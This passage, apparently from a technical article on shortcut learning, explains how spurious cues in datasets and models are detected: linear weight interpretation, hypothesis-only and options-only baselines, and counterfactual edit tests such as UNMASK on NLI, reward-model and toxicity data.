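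### Why a small weight doesn't clear a cue

Correlated inputs can also hide a shortcut from someone reading weights. Suppose a mail server adds both its name and the word "relay" to every email it handles, and no other email contains either word. A spam filter needs to add 4 to its score when they appear. It can do this in many ways:

| Filter | Weight of server name | Weight of "relay" | Total |
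|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | −1 | 5 | 4 |

All three filters give identical answers on these emails, although the server's name looks decisive in A and appears to count against spam in C. Training often penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours B (8, against 16 for A and 26 for C). If the server added ten such words, this penalty would give each a weight of only 0.4. An auditor who read only weights above 1 would miss the cue, and deleting one word would lower the score by just 0.4, so the test has to remove all ten together. Naive Bayes would overcount the cue by giving each word the full weight, but this would make the cue easier to spot.

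scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* contains a real example, a model that predicts the logarithm of wages for 534 people surveyed in 1985. When the developers refitted it on different subsets, the weights for age and experience kept trading places: whenever one was positive, the other was negative. In the rows they print, experience is exactly age minus years of education minus six, so the two inputs carry nearly the same information. In one fit, age had a weight of −0.031 and experience +0.035. The first number alone suggests that older workers earn less. But someone who has finished school gains a year of experience with every year of age, so the combined effect is about +0.004, or a 1% higher wage.

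Units complicate the comparison too. In the same fit, not belonging to a union had a weight of −0.117, about twice the size of the weight for a year of education. But education varies much more between people, so multiplying each weight by its input's standard deviation reverses the order, giving roughly 0.045 for union membership and 0.143 for education.

A large weight can also be misleading. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> = *s* + *d* and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *d*, where *s* is the signal and *d* is unrelated interference. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5, and subtracting the second from the first gives the signal, 3. The correct weights are therefore 1 and −1, even though *x*<sub>2</sub> contains no information about *s* by itself. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor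 variable*. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may still need age to predict the disease from blood pressure.

One remedy, which *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) credits to Haufe and colleagues, is to compute how each input varies together with the model's output. This covariance is zero for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the method excludes the suppressor. In all three filters, the covariance is the same for the server's name and "relay", so the method doesn't miss one because the filter puts its weight on the other. But it also flags "relay" in filter A, which ignores that word. An auditor who wants to know what the model responds to still needs the weights or a test.

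*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that such cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. This slightly overstates the problem, because a weight does correctly give the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed. The mistake is to read the weight as a measure of how well that input predicts the label.

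### Pixel 412

A large weight on pixel 412 means little by itself, since that pixel may be part of a digit in one image and blank in another. To interpret a linear model, the auditor has to view all 784 weights together as an image.

Sometimes plotting a model's weights as an image is enough to reveal a shortcut. If a linear classifier separated stars from moons by their position, the image would have two light quarters and two dark ones. A photographer's tag that always appeared in the same corner would show up as a patch there.

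But suppose a white tag of 20 pixels appears in only one class, placed at random in each image and wrapping around the edges. On average it makes every pixel brighter by 20/784 ≈ 0.026, so a linear classifier can use total brightness, and its weights form a flat grey square. The dark grey background in the earlier example of vertical and horizontal bars would produce the same flat square. The auditor could tell that brightness mattered, but not whether it came from a tag or a background.

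Pixel weights are even harder to interpret because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a model can divide weight among them in different ways, as it can with the header words. *Explainable AI needs formalization* also suggests that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in images. A large weight on the sky might then mean that the model is correcting for a dark day, even if the sky contains no information about the label.

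A network with a hidden layer has a separate weight picture for every unit in its first layer, and the pictures don't show how later layers combine those units. Ribeiro and colleagues grouped similar neighbouring pixels into patches to make images more readable, so an explanation could point to a guitar's fretboard. They acknowledged that patches can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the cue is the colour of the whole image.

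### Who decides what belongs

When a model's inputs have names, an auditor can list the ones it uses and delete specific ones. Deciding which inputs the model should use required other knowledge, and how much varied widely between the cases.

Ordinary knowledge of English was enough to spot the shortcuts in the newsgroups. Ribeiro and colleagues showed the atheism classifier's explanations to crowd workers with no machine-learning expertise and asked them which words to remove. The workers never saw the web pages that the researchers used for scoring. After three rounds of removing words and retraining, which took each worker under 11 minutes in total, the classifiers did much better on those pages. With the better method of choosing which posts to show, workers removed 200 words on average, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174.

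The asthma rule looked wrong even to people without medical training, but they needed doctors to explain it. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, Caruana recalls that the team raised the rule at its next project meeting, where the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern and explained how hospitals treated asthmatics. Without that explanation, the team could have mistaken the rule for noise or for a medical discovery.

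Whether the rule needs fixing also depends on who will use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the same pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer can reasonably want to predict outcomes under the care patients normally receive, which for asthmatics includes the intensive care that lowers their risk.

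## Tests that remove the intended signal

A deep network's weights can't be read as a list of words, but testers can look for shortcuts without examining the weights. They delete the part of each input that the task depends on, train a classifier on what remains, and compare its accuracy with chance. If a spam filter trained on emails without their subjects and bodies can still tell spam from other email, it must be using the rest of the header. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) call such experiments "dataset ablations", a name they borrow from earlier work.

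Chance here means the score of a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the most common label. This varies between datasets, which makes raw accuracies hard to compare. Suppose a classifier solves a share *s* of the examples and guesses on the others. Its accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*) × chance, which gives

$$s=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to *s* = 20% when chance accuracy is 50%, and to *s* = 47% when it is 25%. Many cues only make one label somewhat more likely, so *s* is a rough measure rather than a count of spoiled examples.

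### Half of a sentence pair

To build SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences (the hypotheses): one that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. A hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal which of the three it is. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and of neighbouring word pairs. It got 67.0% right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%, so *s* is about one half. On MultiNLI, which has premises from more varied sources such as fiction and telephone calls, it got 53.9%, against 35.4% for the most common label.

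The cues came from the ways workers saved effort when writing the sentences. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, so workers used it in false sentences. They also used "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. For sentences that might be true, they added a purpose or an adjective like "tall". The official instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence about two dogs in a field, and "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the five words most strongly associated with entailment. Sentences that might be true also tended to be longer, so length was a cue too. No single word accounted for much of the effect, since none of the top five words for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

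Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets with a neural network:

| Dataset | Sentence pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
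| SciTail | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the network beat the best published result (80.6%) without seeing a single premise.

The results don't show that the bottom four datasets are clean, because these are also the four smallest, and on each of them the network gave every example the same label. In DPR, for example, the premises contain a pronoun, as in "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypotheses repeat the premise with the pronoun replaced by a noun. One hypothesis claims that people raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves. A person can see that this is wrong without the premise, so deleting the premise removes almost nothing. The network still scored at chance, probably because it had failed to learn anything from so few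 examples.

A model can also score above chance by using general knowledge, since some hypotheses can be judged true or false from that alone. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language. But general knowledge can't explain why long hypotheses tend to be labeled neutral.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the full models of the time, which saw both sentences, used these cues. They split the SNLI test set into the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and the ones it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap fits that conclusion, but the second group may also contain more examples that are difficult or ambiguous for other reasons. The best model must also have used the premises,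 because a model that behaved just like the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the second group.

Those results are now eight years old, and later datasets have had mixed success in avoiding the problem. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) was a harder benchmark, collected in three rounds. In the second round, the language model RoBERTa scored 43.3% with both sentences and 42.6% with only the hypothesis. Guessing among the three labels would score about 33%, so nearly all of RoBERTa's small lead over guessing could have come from cues in the hypothesis. Using a language model to write the hypotheses seems to have made the problem worse. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a naive Bayes classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses. It scored 64% on new hypotheses from SNLI and 82% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, none of which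 were in its training data.

### Nothing but stop words

In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) deleted every word except stop words like "and", "of" and "the", shuffled the remaining words, and trained BERT on the result. Each dataset had two equally common labels, so chance accuracy was 50%.

| Dataset | Task | Stop words only | Full text |
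|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment of reviews | 77.3% | 97.6% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 68.7% | 94.2% |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 63.1% | 66.9% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Sentiment of film reviews | 60.5% | 85.2% |
| SST | Sentiment of film reviews | 60.3% | 92.4% |
| Twitter | Emotion in tweets | 57.8% | 98.4% |

The most worrying result in the table is for BoolQ, where deleting every content word from the question and the passage lowered BERT's score by less than four points. It's therefore unclear how much reading comprehension the full-text score measured.

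Liusie and colleagues argue that a human reader should learn nothing about a review's sentiment label from shuffled stop words, but the list they used includes "no" and "not". Reviews with many of these words are more likely to be negative, so some of the intended signal probably survived the deletion.

They also tested whether a model trained on full text learns the stop-word cue. BERT, trained on complete IMDB reviews and tested on shuffled stop words, scored 57.7%, well below the 68.7% achievable from the same words. A network with the same design but no pretraining scored 60.0%. Neither model was trained on anything like this input, so these scores may understate how much the models use stop words in normal text. A second check used complete tweets, where the statistics from film reviews no longer apply. The predictions of the network without pretraining still followed the film reviews'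 stop-word pattern, while BERT's showed only a mild bias. So although the cue was in the training data for both models, BERT mostly did not use it.

### Pictures without their subject

The same experiment works on images. In *Evaluation of Face Datasets as Tools for Assessing the Performance of Face Recognition Methods*, Shamir (2008) cut a small piece of background out of each photo in several face datasets. The pieces looked blank and contained no face, hair or clothing. A general image classifier still identified the person with an accuracy of 13.5% to 99%, depending on the dataset, probably because photos of one person were often taken in one session, with the same lighting and camera position.

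Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays, often using images of infected and healthy patients from different collections. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained networks on the remaining border. They got similar results to those with the whole image. The border can include shoulders and a little lung, but it's probably much less useful than the lungs for diagnosing a lung infection.

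Another way to remove the intended signal is to keep the whole image but change the label from the patient's diagnosis to the image's source. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018), the study behind the metal tokens described earlier, used this test. A network identified the hospital system with over 99.9% accuracy. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The network trained to detect pneumonia using data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two, and 0.815 at a third.

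Ordinary photo collections are recognisable too. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. Researchers have since built much larger and more varied collections, partly to avoid this kind of bias. Liu and He repeated the test on three of them in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), and a modern network was right 84.7% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Memorising images could not alone explain this score, because when they split a single collection into three random parts and treated these as separate datasets, the network could not identify which part new images came from.

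Recognising the source is a shortcut only if the label depends on the source, as it did with the two hospitals. Identifying which website a photo came from doesn't help a model tell cats from dogs if both animals are equally common on every site.

### Multiple choice without the question

Many tests of current language models are multiple-choice exams, and the equivalent experiment is to hide the question and show only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They tested it on questions that it had not trained on. The last column applies the correction for guessing from above:

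| Benchmark | Chance | Options only | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMMU-Pro asks about pictures, and the model saw neither the picture nor the question.

Several of these benchmarks are revisions meant to improve on the originals. MMLU-Pro raised the number of options from four to ten, with GPT-4 Turbo writing the extra wrong answers, and its *s* is nearly double MMLU's. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Models that are simply prompted with the options do worse on it than on HellaSwag, as its makers intended. But the trained model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

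But most models tested on these benchmarks haven't had this training. The same Qwen model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without the training. They also note that a model able to answer from the options alone may not do so when it is given the question too.

Stronger models do well when shown only the answer options, without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 language models on three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering significantly raised their options-only scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

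A model that answers without seeing the question isn't obviously cheating. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium, it can reason that a teacher would probably ask which is renewable, and answer "trees". That takes some knowledge of resources, whereas picking 1.5 because it's the "messiest" number in a list takes none. Balepur and colleagues read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC and found both kinds of strategy. When a model guessed what the question was, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong. The explanations may not describe how the models chose, although they passed three standard checks. In one, the researchers planted oddities such as a duplicated option, and the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

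Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to measure how much of an options-only score comes from shortcuts. They had three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the hidden question. They counted an item as a shortcut only if the models chose the right answer but guessed the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the second condition cut the share of items counted as shortcuts from 83% to 6%. The share was 12% on MMLU and 31% on HellaSwag.

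These counts could be wrong in either direction. They are too high if a model guesses the answer by luck and the question wrongly, because that counts as a shortcut. They are too low if a model saw an item in training and "infers" the question by remembering it, and according to the same audit, 47% of TruthfulQA's items appear online. The judge that compared the questions also agreed with human annotators only 82% of the time, so the 6% figure is only approximate, but the fall from 83% is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

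The audit also contains some evidence on whether models use these cues when they can see the question. If they did, they should score higher on the shortcut items. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on the shortcut items and 77% on the others. Leaving out the shortcut items didn't change the models' ranking. The shortcut items might be harder in other ways, which could hide a benefit, but there's no sign here that the cues inflate ordinary scores by much.

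The opposite experiment keeps the question and hides the options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 current models questions from medical exams, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the models had to write their own answers. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of cues in the options, because recognising a diagnosis in a list is easier than producing it, even for a student who doesn't use such cues, and some exam questions make little sense without their options.

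Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested for memorisation by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the missing question. The strongest models succeeded on about one question in four, as judged by another language model. Their accuracy held up on the questions they couldn't reconstruct, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their scores. But Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a model may have seen a question even if it can't reconstruct it.

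### Cues that vanish with the signal

Every test described so far can miss a cue that depends on the deleted part of the input. Gururangan and colleagues found such a cue in SNLI. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of the entailed pairs but only 0.2% of the others, probably because workers wrote true sentences by deleting words from the premise. The three labels are about equally common, so a model that answered "entailment" whenever it saw complete overlap would be right on about 96% of those pairs.

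A model that relies on word overlap would also accept that "man bites dog" follows from "dog bites man". No hypothesis-only test can find this shortcut, because without the premise there is no overlap to measure. The single-word statistics in Gardner and colleagues' work on competency problems would miss it for the same reason. To catch such a model, the tester has to show it both sentences, using pairs in which overlap points to the wrong answer. HANS, a later test set, was built for this purpose.

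## Tests that change one cue at a time

Suppose a spam filter wrongly flags most of the ordinary emails that come through one mail server. It may be using the server's name, or those emails may be newsletters that resemble spam in other ways. To find out, a tester can delete the name from each email and run the filter again. A change like this, which removes or adds one cue and leaves the correct label the same, is a *counterfactual edit*. Its effect on one input is

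$$\Delta p = p(\text{label}\mid\text{edited input}) - p(\text{label}\mid\text{original input})$$

where the label is the one that accompanies the cue in the training data. If the filter's probability of spam falls from 0.90 to 0.55, the shift is −35 percentage points. The average over many emails measures how much the filter relies on the name. Because the rest of the input stays in place, such an edit can also expose cues like word overlap, which disappear in a hypothesis-only test.

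### Keeping the cue and changing the label

HANS also tests for reliance on word overlap. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models use three unreliable rules to judge whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The first, the overlap rule, accepts any hypothesis made from the premise's words. The second accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so "the man slept" would follow from "the dog that bit the man slept". The third accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as "the dog barked" from "if the dog barked, the man woke". HANS contains many pairs on which these rules give the wrong answer, and BERT did very poorly on it after training on MultiNLI.

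Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, repeated the test with BERT and RoBERTa, training each three times. These are the average accuracies:

| HANS examples | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Not entailed, same words | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| Not entailed, unbroken run of words | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| Not entailed, complete grammatical unit | 5.3% | 40.7% |
| All examples, including entailed ones | 52.4% | 74.5% |

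BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the overlap rule predicts. But a model that couldn't parse relative clauses would fail some of the same examples even if it had no preference for overlap. HANS can't fully separate these two explanations because it keeps the cue and changes the correct label, whereas a counterfactual edit would reduce the overlap and keep the label.

Waterbirds makes that kind of edit easy, because Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. A tester can put the same bird on a lake and then in a forest, and any change in the prediction must come from the background or the pasting. Their published code lets others change the backgrounds and group sizes. The usual worst-group score is based on groups containing different birds, so it measures the background's effect less directly.

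### From a proposed rule to a tested one

Both tests began with a cue that somebody already suspected. Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to suggest the cues instead. They gave GPT-4o 5,000 training pairs from MultiNLI, in batches of 40 and without the labels. GPT-4o proposed surface patterns that shouldn't matter to the task, writing each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one rule returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words.

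This produced 625 rules. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the rules that didn't work. Removing duplicates and failures left 172.

The next step measures how strongly each rule goes with a label. Negation words appear in 31.6% of contradictions and, judging by the other published figures, in about 14% of the remaining pairs. The odds are therefore 0.316/0.684 ≈ 0.46 and 0.14/0.86 ≈ 0.16, and dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.86. (Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives this number for "never" alone, but their tables show that it belongs to the whole list of 21 words.)

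Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the one observed if the rule and the label were unrelated. Testing 172 rules against three labels takes 516 tests, so about 26 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if no rule were linked to any label. To limit this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05/516. It accepts that result and all those before it, which keeps the expected share of false discoveries to about 5%. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this on 70% of the data and required each link to hold in the other 30%. They then ranked the remaining links by a combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision, and kept ten.

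So far, the procedure has examined only the data. To test a model, Ravuru and Srivastava have GPT-4o rewrite pairs so that a rule no longer returns true but the relation between the sentences stays the same. The rule's code confirms that the cue is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new pair without being told the intended answer, and rejects the edit if its label differs from that answer. A paired *t*-test compares the average shift in the tested model's probability with how much the shift varies between pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the test is significant at the 1% level. One full run cost about $10 in language-model fees.

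### Nine cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa

The table lists all ten cues. The shifts are for BERT, in percentage points.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs edited | Shift | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
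| Hypothesis over 1.5 times the premise's length | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
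| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | No | No |

The cue with the highest odds ratio failed the test on both models, but the result is better described as undecided. Only 27 distinct pairs survived the editing, and by Ravuru and Srivastava's own calculation, the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's average shift was almost as large as the one for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava take the failure as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general,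 but this cue is a poor example of it.

The difference between the models is more informative, because both received the same edits. On three of the contradiction cues, RoBERTa's shift stayed below 3 points in all three training runs. The samples are too small to rule out that RoBERTa relies weakly on these cues, but BERT's shift was clearly larger.

Those three cues also show why the edits are useful. Before editing any examples, Ravuru and Srivastava ran an easier check on the original data. They looked at examples where a cue was present but its usual label was wrong, and asked whether the model still predicted that label unusually often. Both models did so for all ten cues. RoBERTa's mistakes had therefore suggested that it used the three cues, but removing them barely changed its predictions.

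They could then use the confirmed rules in training. Their most successful method for HANS combined BERT with a small model that saw only the cues, so BERT gained less by learning what the cues already predicted. They also reweighted the examples to balance cues and labels. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points to 78.6%. But BERT was still right on only 19.3% of the non-entailed examples whose hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise.

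Much of the gain may be possible without the elaborate search for cues. With the same method but no reweighting, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS using UNMASK's rules and 60.5% using the ten single words most associated with the labels. The 60.5% comes from one training run, and HANS results vary a lot between runs.

### Reliance and spuriousness

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on film reviews, where the statistical stage selected words like "superb" and "stupid". They had enough examples to test eight cues on IMDB and five on SST-2. The edits confirmed none of them, and the average shift was under one point on both datasets. They had expected this because such words express the labeled sentiment.

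BERT may still use "superb" even though removing it changes its predictions little. The edited review has to stay positive, so other praise must remain or replace the word. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, which leaves plenty of other evidence for the same answer. As with the mail server's duplicate header words, removing one of several equivalent cues has little effect. The result is more useful as a control, because it suggests that rewriting by GPT-4o doesn't by itself disturb BERT's predictions much.

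For the toxic comments in CivilComments, by contrast, the edits confirmed all ten cues on both models. Six of the rules contained names of groups such as Muslims or Black people. Retraining only BERT's last layer, with groups balanced using the rules, raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with the 70.1% an earlier team had reached using hand-labelled groups. But the largest shift, 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults like "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so BERT's reliance on them may not be a shortcut.

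### What else the edit changes

One published edit starts with a premise about temples in Nepal and a hypothesis that contradicts it using "neither" and "no one". GPT-4o replaced these with "cannot" and "unknown". The code's rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counted the negation cue as gone even though the hypothesis still contains a negation. A model that responds to negation in general would still have its cue, so edits like this understate how much a model relies on it.

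The same edit removed four cues at once, as is standard when several occur together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the shift is therefore an upper limit on any one cue's contribution. On CivilComments they also removed cues one at a time, and one of the ten, exclamations, was no longer significant for BERT. The three overlap cues for MultiNLI are nearly the same cue anyway. Reducing a pair to two shared words probably means rewording most of the hypothesis, since "the" and "is" count too. The reworded pair may simply be harder.

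An edit can also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MultiNLI edits and judged that five had drifted in meaning, for example by softening "never" to "rarely". If the correct label changes in 10% of pairs, even a model that ignores the cue could lower its probability for the old label by up to 10 points on average. Most of the shifts in the table are about that size or smaller. The drift was usually mild and RoBERTa barely reacted to some of the edits, so drift probably contributes much less than 10 points, but a threshold of 3 points is too low to rule it out as the cause of a shift.

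*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a stricter version for large language models. The method proposes cues from 30 inputs per dataset and tests each cue on 766 to 2,500 inputs. It rewrites each input twice, once to promote the cue and once to remove it. A language model then discards cues whose edits introduce other differences. The method also drops cues that the tested model regularly mentions when explaining its answers, because the aim is to find influences those explanations leave out.

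### Preference data with no model to test

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first half of their procedure to RewardBench2, a benchmark for *reward models*. These models score answers by how much people would prefer them, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The strongest links included:

| Subset | Cue in the answer | Goes with | Odds ratio |
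|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words, such as "sorry" | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Ties | Bulleted list of under ten words | Preferred | 4.35 |
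| Ties | Names of Harry Potter houses | Preferred | 3.60 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headings | Preferred | 2.83 |

In the sixth subset, on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate rules passed.

Ravuru and Srivastava did not run the causal test in this part of the work. They edited no answers and examined no reward model, so the table describes what a model could exploit in this benchmark. Some of the cues may not be spurious. Refusing to reveal personal information, for example, is often the right response, and its odds ratio of 161 may mostly reflect that. Ravuru and Srivastava dismiss the Harry Potter cue as noise from one topic.

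The missing test, which changes one cue at a time, is feasible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used answers rewritten by GPT-4o to diagnose biases, including biases toward length and vagueness, in reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses edits to repair a reward model by adding a suspected cue to the rejected answer and retraining the model to keep rejecting it.

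### Larger language models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by present standards. Ravuru and Srivastava chose them because earlier research had established which cues each one used, so they could check their results against those findings. Several other teams have looked for shortcuts in larger models.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues in training data and reversed them at test time. In one dataset, the texts had four emotion labels, from neutral to excitement. The researchers added an opening sentence saying where the author wrote the text. It named either a country or a city, and countries were more common when the emotion was stronger. BERT scored 91.5% when the pattern held and 33.7% when it was reversed, although none of the place names in the test had appeared in training. It had learned the categories "country" and "city", which a bag-of-words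 encoding doesn't represent. Zhou and colleagues also tested Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and found that larger models weren't always more resistant to such cues.

A shortcut can also lie in a sentence's grammar. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, looked at *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. They trained OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own template. Then they tested the models with the usual template and with one borrowed from another kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored as follows:

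| Wording of the prompt | Usual template | Borrowed template |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The model kept giving the trained answer when antonyms had changed the prompt's meaning, which suggests that the meaning had little effect on its answer. But the grammar alone can't have been enough, because random words in the same grammatical pattern lowered the score to 13%. The test's design also explains part of the drop with a borrowed template. All the sentences said only that two things were related, so the template was one of the few signs of which relation the researchers wanted.

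Shaib and colleagues then tested models they had not trained. On a sentiment task with synonyms, accuracy fell from 85% on the first group of templates to 48% on the second for OLMo-2 7B, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. They call the GPT-4o result speculative because they couldn't confirm that the model had trained on the relevant data. They sorted the templates by whether the model had answered correctly with the original wording, so templates that were difficult for any reason ended up in the second group. Some of the fall would therefore occur even if grammar had no effect.

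In experiments from 2026, researchers tested which of two cues a language model learns when both predict the label perfectly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to separate Spanish code from English prose, then gave it Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language. The training data fit both cues equally well, so language counts as a shortcut only if the designer wanted a code detector.

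The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. They gave each feature a strength *s*, much like a chess rating, so that the model's average log-odds in favour of feature *A* over feature *B* on the conflicting examples is roughly

$$D(A,B)\approx s_A-s_B$$

A gap of 4, for example, means the model favours the stronger feature by odds of about 55 to 1. When the researchers left out one pair and predicted it from the rest, they got the winner right 92.4% of the time. Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn tone or style instead if either was correlated with lying in its training data. Harmful advice was stronger relative to other features in a model with 27 billion parameters.

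Training on one of the two conflicting combinations, labelled according to the weaker feature, was enough to correct the other in 69% of cases. It usually failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

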